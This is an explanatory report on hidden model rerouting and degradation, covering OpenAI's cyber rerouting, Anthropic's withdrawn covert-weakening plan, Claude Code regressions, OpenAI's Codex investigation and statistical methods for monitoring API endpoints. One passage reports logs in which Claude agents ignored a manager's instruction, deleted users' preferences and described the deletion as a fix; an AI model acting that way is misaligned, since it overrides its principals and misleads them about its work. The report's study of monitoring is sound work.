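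OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, confirms that the company rerouted some requests on purpose. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability, so it used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model in that field. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, might occasionally trigger it. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, so one false alarm could affect a developer's other work.

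OpenAI documented the rerouting, but most users would have had to know where to look. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice when a request was rerouted. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days. It also offered to restore access to affected users who verified their identity, though the subscriber on Hacker News reported that the rerouting returned after he did.

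### A weaker answer under the same name

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard that users couldn't have discovered by checking the model's name. When its classifiers detected Claude Fable 5 helping to develop frontier language models, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective without replacing it. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, the technical document published with the model, in which Anthropic said these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". According to the methods Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction (steering vectors), or apply a small amount of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning).

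Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It argued that the work already broke its terms of service and that the safeguard would avoid helping the people most willing to break them work faster. Fortune (2026) reported critics' response that a tool should either do what someone asks or openly refuse. Within days, Anthropic apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic would now visibly route flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

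Substituting another model makes the original harder to measure, even when the substitution is visible. In one set of results from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to the older Opus 4.8, which brought the combined score down to 22.0%. If every task counted equally, about 15% were diverted. The two models answered different tasks, and the diverted ones may have been harder, so the gap between the pass rates doesn't show exactly how much the substitution lowered the score.

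The abandoned plan also later gave people a reason to suspect hidden limits. In November 2026, developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging machine-learning work, which Anthropic denied. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes an artist whose image model, built with Claude, still drew broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini drew clean ones after 4,000. One attempt with each assistant isn't enough to tell sabotage from ordinary bad work.

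The head of a dating company had better evidence in his firm's logs. As he presented them, they showed Claude's agents removing members' skin-tone preferences after a manager had asked to keep every preference that didn't hurt accuracy, and Claude then reporting the deletion as a fix. If the logs are genuine, Claude ignored an instruction and described its work misleadingly. They don't show that Anthropic told it to do so, or that anything about the model had changed.

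## Coding assistants that users said had worsened in 2025 and 2026

Programmers can often document a complaint better than other users. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read files, edit them and run tests in a long series of steps, and Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. In spring 2026, many programmers said that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful, and one of them had kept enough records to compare March with early February. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, confirmed that three changes the company had made had worsened the tool, but its account only partly agreed with the programmer's.

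### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | In force | Models | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, less careful work |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits reached sooner |
| Limit on answer length in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Slightly worse code |

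None of these changes touched the models' weights. They affected Claude Code and two related products, and Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

Anthropic set the default effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic found in its tests that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much less delay on most tasks, so it made medium the default. A slight average loss can still be large for programmers who bring mostly hard tasks.

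Anthropic explained this change in a dialog inside Claude Code, and Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said the changelog had also mentioned it, according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2026) reported that many users still complained that Anthropic hadn't highlighted the change. One programmer wrote that he learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived" and he had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic added reminders at startup, but most users stayed on medium effort. On April 7, Anthropic changed the default back to high. VentureBeat describes that day's changelog entry as covering business plans and customers who pay through the API or a cloud service, so individual subscribers may have waited longer.

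The caching bug involved prompt caching, which Anthropic uses to save time and money. A model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends it the whole conversation, including its earlier reasoning, on every turn. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of the conversation for a while and processes only the new part. If the user stays away long enough, Anthropic discards the copy and has to process the whole conversation again on the next request.

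Anthropic's engineers tried to make that restart cheaper. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would delete the old reasoning and send a shorter request. It was supposed to do this once, but after one idle hour it deleted the reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the latest block.

Suppose Claude works out that an odd-looking function has to stay because another program depends on it, and the programmer then goes to lunch. When she returns, Claude can still see the function and its own edits, but not its reason for leaving the function alone, so it may delete the function a few turns later. If she sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude loses even its reasoning about the current step.

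Because Claude Code kept removing text, its requests also stopped matching the cached copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Other changes may also have contributed. VentureBeat reports that on the day the bug shipped, Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time. Anthropic estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. Another user had analyzed nearly 120,000 API calls and concluded that the lifetime of Claude Code's cache had dropped from an hour to five minutes in early March. Anthropic's staff confirmed a deliberate change on March 6 but denied that it was a regression, because a longer cache costs more to write and doesn't always recoup that cost.

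Anthropic added the length limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The system prompt instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps in which it reads or edits a file or runs a command) and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal tests. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

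Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give its size. A company that runs many evaluations will sometimes see one fall by 3% by chance, although the drop in both models makes chance less likely. If the 3% means three percentage points, a user would have seen one extra failure in about 33 tasks, and the line was live for only four days. Hardly anyone could have noticed that effect on its own, especially since the line was added on the same day a new model was released.

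### What 6,852 session files showed

The best-known outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who posted an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page on April 2. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" and reports that she said the decline started in February. According to TechRadar, she added that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

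The numbers come from the analysis in her post, also published separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude itself wrote the analysis from one programmer's logs, which cover 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls on four projects between January 30 and April 1.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
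|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Most of these figures count Claude's actions, so they don't depend on anyone's memory of how good it used to be. The analysis's further conclusion, that Claude was reasoning less, is an inference.

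Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning in early March, so the length of the hidden reasoning had to be estimated from signatures, strings of characters that the logs preserved for each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was also visible, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block had about 2,200 characters up to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12.

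The fall to 720 is a 67% drop. VentureBeat describes a viral post on X that presented this figure as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become. The figure measures only the length of the reasoning, and quality doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to length.

Laurenzo's date for the start of the decline doesn't match the dates of Anthropic's three changes. Most of the estimated decline came in February, before any of them. When Anthropic lowered the default effort on March 4, the estimate hardly changed and, if anything, rose slightly. One possible explanation is that the new default didn't apply to these sessions. Laurenzo wrote in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread from April 6, about having run Claude at maximum effort.

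The caching bug fits the logs better. Interruptions and self-corrections were highest in the period that began on March 24, and the bug appeared on March 26. Checking whether Claude recovered after Anthropic fixed the bug would have been a much stronger test, but the logs end on April 1, too early for that.

The programmer's work also changed. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. A commenter in *Issue* suggested that dozens of agents adding code at this rate might have produced a program that no model could maintain. The baseline is also thin, since the analysis's percentages imply only about 16,000 tool calls up to February 12, or 7% of the total. The biggest weekly drop in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, came between the last days of January and the first week of February, when the analysis still counts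 Claude as good, so the ratio evidently depends a lot on the kind of work.

Some of the analysis's most quoted figures are weaker still. benvanik had written a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" and forces Claude to continue. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but he wrote it because Claude had started to use such phrases, so it may simply not have been running earlier. The report's breakdowns by category and by day also add up to 149 and 176, not 173.

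The analysis also examined whether Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times, as many users suspected. It found that after March 8 the median signature length varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before, and cited this as evidence of rationing. The highest hourly median came from just 13 blocks of reasoning at 1 a.m., and the next highest from 50 blocks at 6 a.m. Without those two hours, the variation is 2.6-fold, the same as before March 8.

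### Cherny's reply and the February decline

Cherny answered on GitHub and repeated his reply on Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was a "UI-only change" that didn't affect how much Claude reasoned. He suggested that Claude might have detected that reasoning was missing from the transcripts, but not that it was still happening. Hidden reasoning can't explain the February decline, because the logs showed all the reasoning until March 4.

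Cherny offered another cause for February. On February 9, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. The date fits very well, since the high estimates end on February 8. But because a new model came out that day, the analysis may also be comparing Opus 4.6 with whichever model the programmer used before. The analysis doesn't state which model ran the early sessions.

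Complaints from users of other products support this. In *Issue*, people who used Opus 4.6 through Copilot or Amazon's Kiro said the model had the same habit of announcing a "simplest fix" and then writing bad code. Anthropic's three changes did not affect those products. But a programmer who used Claude through Roo Code had noticed no problems, although his colleagues on Claude Code were complaining.

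Hours after his first reply, bcherny reported on five transcripts that a user had submitted. All the requests had used high effort, so the lower default hadn't caused the errors. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, but it had been right on the turns where it reasoned deeply. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested turning it off temporarily. One commenter did so and saw a huge improvement, but another still got poor answers.

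In its April 23 account, Anthropic neither identified adaptive thinking as a cause nor ruled it out. Willison (2026) concluded from that account that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not the cause. This conclusion is well supported for the three changes in March and April, but the decline that Laurenzo dated to February still has no agreed explanation. One plausible explanation is the way Opus 4.6 allots its reasoning.

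### The benchmark that fell from second to tenth

On April 12, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", slang for deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy on a hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth.

*Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes an objection from Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, who found that the two BridgeBench results came from different sets of tasks, six in the earlier test and 30 in the retest. On the six tasks they shared, Claude's score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one fabricated answer. Nobody had repeated the runs to see how much the score varied by chance.

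If the scores are on the same scale, Claude must have averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks, which were harder for it than the original six. BridgeMind didn't have the earlier Claude's answers to the new tasks, so it couldn't show a decline.

The dates Anthropic published 11 days later for its three changes further weaken the claim. BridgeMind said the first score was a week old, so it was measured while the lower default effort and the caching bug were both in effect. By April 12, Anthropic had reversed the lower default and fixed the bug, and it had not yet added the length limit. If the three changes had affected BridgeBench, the score should have gone up.

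### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic didn't overlook the effect of lower effort so much as underrate it. The other two changes got past its checks entirely.

The caching bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and most automated tests don't pause that long. Two unrelated changes then hid it from the engineers looking for it: an internal experiment with how Anthropic's servers queued messages, and a change to the display of reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

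The first set of evaluations was too narrow to detect the effect of the length limit. Each evaluation would also have needed many tasks to detect a small drop. If a model passes 80% of its tasks, a 3-point drop between two runs equals two standard errors only when each run has about 1,400 tasks.

After faults in how it served its models in 2025, Anthropic promised to keep testing answer quality on its production systems. Tests that send requests directly to the model bypass Claude Code, so they can't detect a fault there that damages the conversation before the model receives it.

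Some outside tests may also have missed the caching bug. While programmers were complaining in *Issue*, two commenters pointed out that an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance showed nothing unusual. Any tracker that starts a new session for each problem would not have detected the bug.

Anthropic's remedies mostly address these gaps:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
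- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will test the effect of individual lines.
- Changes that might make Claude less capable will reach users gradually, after a waiting period.
- The automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 that context and the faulty change, it found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

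The list doesn't include tests with long or interrupted sessions, which would have been the most direct check for the caching bug. And the reviewer succeeded on only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic said that users who sent in their sessions or posted reproducible examples had made the repairs possible. It also reset everyone's usage limits. But its public statements had lagged behind its repairs. VentureBeat reported that on April 11, a day after Anthropic fixed the caching bug, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about lost quality. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic pointed to a March 6 post on how to change the effort setting. The article, published on April 16, six days after the caching fix, also mentioned the theory that users'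 expectations had simply risen. Rajesh Jethwa, a software consultant quoted by LeadDev, called the April 23 account constructive but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. By then several users said they had canceled their subscriptions, and Fortune reported complaints from users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had faced similar complaints about Codex half a year earlier. The complaints increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex. A thread on OpenAI's forum called *Codex is rapidly degrading* describes several kinds of problems. Some users said the tool kept hanging, and one said it had been really good in preview but became "almost unusable" once everyone had access.

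OpenAI saw nothing wrong in its own use or its main product statistics, but it investigated anyway and published the results on October 31 as *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). It first updated the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the specific hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All employees switched to the setup that customers used. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn optional code on and off, so that fewer things could differ between requests. A small team then spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes.

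| Suspected cause | How OpenAI tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some hardware works worse | Evaluations on each type; a statistical model of which users kept coming back | Slight problems on older machines, which OpenAI removed |
| Condensing long sessions loses information | Evaluations with repeated condensing | Performance fell each time |
| A newer version of the command-line tool | Evaluations of every version from 0.40 on | No decline |
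| Changes to prompts, or web search | Evaluations of each | No decline |
| The API alters what the model receives | Comparison of the exact input over several months | Two extra line breaks, judged harmless |

The team also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. It later confirmed that the bug had caused Codex to switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean, as users had reported. OpenAI estimated that the bug had affected fewer than one session in 400.

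Tibo and the Codex team attributed the complaints to a combination of small faults and changes in how people used the tool, rather than to a single large fault. For example, more sessions were long enough for Codex to condense them, and users were connecting more outside tools to it. A programmer could therefore get worse results than in August even if the model had not changed.

OpenAI searched more thoroughly than any outsider could have, but readers have to take most of its work on trust. It published almost no scores, so nobody else can judge how large a decline its evaluations would have detected. The hardware finding also rests partly on users' return rates, and people stop using a tool for many reasons besides bad answers.

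The search also missed a fault in a security step that ran before the main program started, which an outside user describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch). By his account, the fault first shipped on October 1 in version 0.43.0, one of the versions OpenAI had evaluated. He reported it on January 8, 2026, with the cause, steps to reproduce it and measurements, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. The fault can't explain complaints from September, and his account doesn't establish how many people it affected.

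## Monitoring APIs from outside with statistical tests

When OpenAI investigated Codex in 2025, its engineers could test each type of hardware and each software version separately. Outsiders see only what the API returns, but they can send the same requests every day or every hour and test statistically whether the answers have changed. Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to do this. The cheapest cost a few dollars a year or less per model and can detect changes far too small for a user to notice.

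### Comparing two samples of answers

Suppose a developer saves ten of Quill's answers to each of 25 prompts in March and collects the same number in April. She wants to know whether the two sets differ by more than two sets from an unchanged service would. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn this question into a hypothesis test. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the March service gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability in April. If nothing has changed, then for every prompt in the set

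$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

The tester chooses the false-alarm rate, often 5%, which is how often the test may reject this equation when it is true. The test's power is how often it rejects the equation when the equation is false.

Counting how often each answer appears doesn't work, because two 50-token answers are hardly ever identical. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, their statistic combines three averages:

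$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

The first term is the average number of matches between two March answers to the same prompt, the second is the average between two April answers, and the third is twice the average between a March answer and an April answer. If answers from the same month match in 12 positions on average but answers from different months match in only 9, *D* is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If Quill hasn't changed, *D* should be close to 0.

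A permutation test shows how large *D* can get by chance. The developer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates *D*, repeating this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a *D* at least as large as the original, she concludes that Quill has changed.

Gao and colleagues tried their test on open models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing the weights. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4%. It could also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to the prompts. After only 42 training steps on computer code, the test detected a change in how a model continued Wikipedia paragraphs more than half the time.

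The researchers then audited 31 endpoints in summer 2024, spending less than $1 on each. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider, and these came from nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models for comparison. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of the originals.

This result shows that some providers didn't reproduce Meta's models faithfully, but it doesn't show that anything changed over time or that the 11 endpoints were worse. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but in the published examples their answers were mainly less varied than the original model's, which a different sampling setting could explain. On programming problems, the size of the statistical difference between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their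 scores.

Passing is not proof of faithfulness either. Together.ai's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

Outsiders can't run closed models such as GPT or Claude themselves, so they need another reference to compare the API against. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared companies that resell access to such models with the official API, and its test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 as different from the official versions. The official API can only be compared with its own past answers, so someone has to start collecting them before the change.

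### Reading one token's logprobs

Continuous monitoring with whole answers or benchmarks is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost with a method they call logprob tracking. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities (logprobs) for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and the method uses these instead of the returned token.

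Because logprobs fluctuate, Chauvin and colleagues repeat the request and average each token's logprob. They do this for two periods and compare the averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\, \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in either period, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token *i* in the first and second periods. A token missing from a reply's list gets the lowest logprob on that list.

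If three tokens have average logprobs of −0.60, −1.20 and −2.50 in March, and −0.62, −1.15 and −2.58 in April, the differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, so *S* is 0.05. No user could see this change, since the first token's probability has fallen only from 54.9% to 53.8%. A permutation test can still detect it if Quill's logprobs normally vary less than that.

The prompt can be meaningless because fine-tuning or quantization typically affects all of a model's weights, and so changes its response to almost any input. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about one percentage point better than the prompt "x".

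To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some on between 1 and 512 examples, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured each method's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a comparison between the original and an altered version than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

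| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

Model Equality Testing probably did worse here than in its own paper because many of the changes were much smaller. Logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while Model Equality Testing needed half the weights to be removed. Logprob tracking's overall lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large.

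The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and cover one request per prompt per hour. Each sample in the comparison had ten replies, so a tester spending $0.14 a year would need ten hours to collect a new sample.

The main obstacle is access to logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 (23%) returned them. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee studied the related problem of whether an API serves a descendant of a known model. Their main screening method worked with a single logprob per token but failed completely without it.

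Tests that use logprobs can also miss faults in sampling, the step that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. In August 2025, a bug in Claude's serving software sometimes dropped the most likely token during this step. If an API calculates its logprobs before sampling, they could look normal while the answers contain strange words.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

B3IT, a method from a later paper by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the model's output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens are almost exactly tied.

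For most prompts at temperature 0, one token is clearly more likely than the rest, so a small change to the model leaves the reply the same. On a border input, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding differences make the reply switch between them when the prompt is repeated. A tiny change to the model can make one token likely enough that the switching stops.

For two competing tokens, the paper's formula for how easily a test can detect a small change reduces to

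$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, *p* is the first token's probability, *T* is the temperature, and *d* measures how much the change shifts the gap between the two tokens' scores. If the tokens are exactly tied, *p* is one half at any temperature, so lowering *T* from 1 to 0.1 raises SNR² from 0.25*d*² to 25*d*², and it keeps growing without limit as *T* approaches 0. If one token's score is ahead by 1, the same reduction lowers SNR² from about 0.20*d*² to 0.005*d*², because *p* approaches 1 so quickly that *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*². Near temperature 0, a prompt is therefore either extremely sensitive to small changes or almost useless for detecting them, a split that Chauvin and colleagues call a phase transition.

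Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but limited numerical precision makes them common in practice. To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those whose replies differ. They collect 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later compare these replies with three new ones to each input.

A few replies can be enough to detect a change. In an idealized case, an unchanged Quill answers a border input with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, so the chance that *m* answers are all identical is $(1/2)^{m-1}$. For ten answers this is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, so ten identical answers would be strong evidence of a change. Real border inputs can be much less even. If the unchanged Quill answered "Yes" 90% of the time, ten identical answers would happen about 35% of the time and would be weak evidence.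 Replies collected close together may also have gone through the same server under similar traffic, which would make them agree more often than independent replies.

In tests on nine altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing run at temperature 0 reached 0.61 at the same cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. B3IT's $2.20 covers a complete test every hour, so it isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking, which covers one request an hour. Ten logprob requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

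Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of them. Doubling the number of prompts and including models that must reason before they answer raised this to 78%. These figures measure how widely outsiders could use the method, not how many endpoints changed.

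Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints from an earlier selection, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, once a day for 23 days. They counted only shifts with at least four days of stable results before and after, and found eight. They could match one directly to a public record, Together AI's changelog. According to the changelog, on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger, entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B. A developer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and received the new one's answers. Two other shifts, both on endpoints for a DeepSeek model, may have been similar swaps.

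B3IT needs a temperature at or near 0, which users can't set on some models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The tester may also have to find new border inputs after each change, since the old ones may no longer produce ties.

### False alarms and delays

If the developer repeats the ten-answer test on Quill every hour, the 0.2% chance of a false alarm on each test adds up to about 17 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would prevent most of them, but she would need more evidence, and therefore more time, to recognize a real change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this trade-off to change-point detection, a branch of statistics that tries to limit false alarms while keeping the delay short.

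One solution is to add up the evidence from many checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service, Stability Monitor, that does this. It sends each endpoint 800 short requests, typically every few hours, and compares the answers with an earlier baseline. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, it reports a change and starts again with a new baseline.

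The team tested it by changing a model on their own server. The next check detected a new model, a new version, quantization and different serving software. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 hourly checks. One weakness is that every check uses the same baseline, so if the baseline happened to be unusual, all later samples would look slightly different from it.

All of these methods also need a service that stays the same long enough to provide a baseline. *KBF* (2026) compared tests for relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. It left out history-based monitors because relays change what is behind them too often.

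### 189 endpoints over four months

In the largest of these field studies, Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They sent "x" to each every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million replies.

They didn't use the permutation test to decide what counted as a change. They calculated *S* between each pair of adjacent windows of 24 replies, roughly one day against the next, and flagged a change only if *S* met two conditions:

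- It was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average, so that endpoints with naturally unsteady logprobs wouldn't set off constant alarms.
- It was greater than 1.0, which means that the tokens' logprobs had moved by more than 1 on average. A shift of 1 raises or lowers a token's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

The rule makes the method much less sensitive. The imaginary change in Quill, with an *S* of 0.05, would have fallen far below the threshold, and so would many of the tiny alterations in the laboratory test. So the study may have missed many small changes.

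It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The monitoring time in this table is the total for all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Monitoring time (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
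| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Although the published weights stay fixed, hosting companies can change how they run a model or serve something else under its name. The raw count exaggerates the contrast with closed models because most of the monitored endpoints served open ones. Still, OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for about a quarter of the monitoring time but only three of the suspected changes.

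Chance alone probably doesn't explain the absence of alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the study's average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, they would have had about six changes during the study. If changes happened independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. The endpoints included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which Liu later suspected OpenAI of silently updating in 2026. Logprob tracking found no change in it between June and December 2025, which suggests that it was stable then but doesn't show whether it changed in 2026.

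In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers had no confirmed list of changes to check their alarms against, so they can't say how many of the 37 were real or how many changes they missed. At least one alarm may have been trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

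B3IT flagged eight shifts on 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. B3IT may have detected smaller changes, its endpoints may have been less stable, or some of its alarms may have been false. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without confirmation from the providers.

Stability Monitor has one confirmed alarm. It reported a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail's staff explained that they had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

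### What an alarm leaves open

The Parasail alarm showed that the answers had changed, but the explanation came from Parasail. None of these methods can distinguish a retrained model from a new chip, or show whether the new answers are better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation. Someone who gets an alarm about Quill could run more expensive tests of its letters, and would know which day's answers to compare.

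Some endpoints vary so much that an alarm doesn't point to a particular change. When Leshin and colleagues monitored one version of the model Kimi K2 in November 2025, they found no changes on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to a mix of machines rather than changing its service every few hours.

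A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect with any of these methods. If Anthropic's misrouting of 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025 had been random, someone who sent one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of not reaching a wrong server all day. Even one bad reply in 24 would barely change the average. Methods that use only the first token can also miss changes in length, such as when a provider makes the model more likely to stop early. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, but users who complained about "lazy" answers in 2023 had a similar concern.

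Providers can also make monitoring harder. On September 24, 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. There is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stop monitoring, and paying for 16 tokens an hour would raise the yearly cost to only about $1.70. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the monitoring prompts and keep returning the old answers. Testers could respond by varying their prompts. Chauvin and colleagues also argue that getting caught would hurt a provider's reputation more than the undisclosed change itself would.

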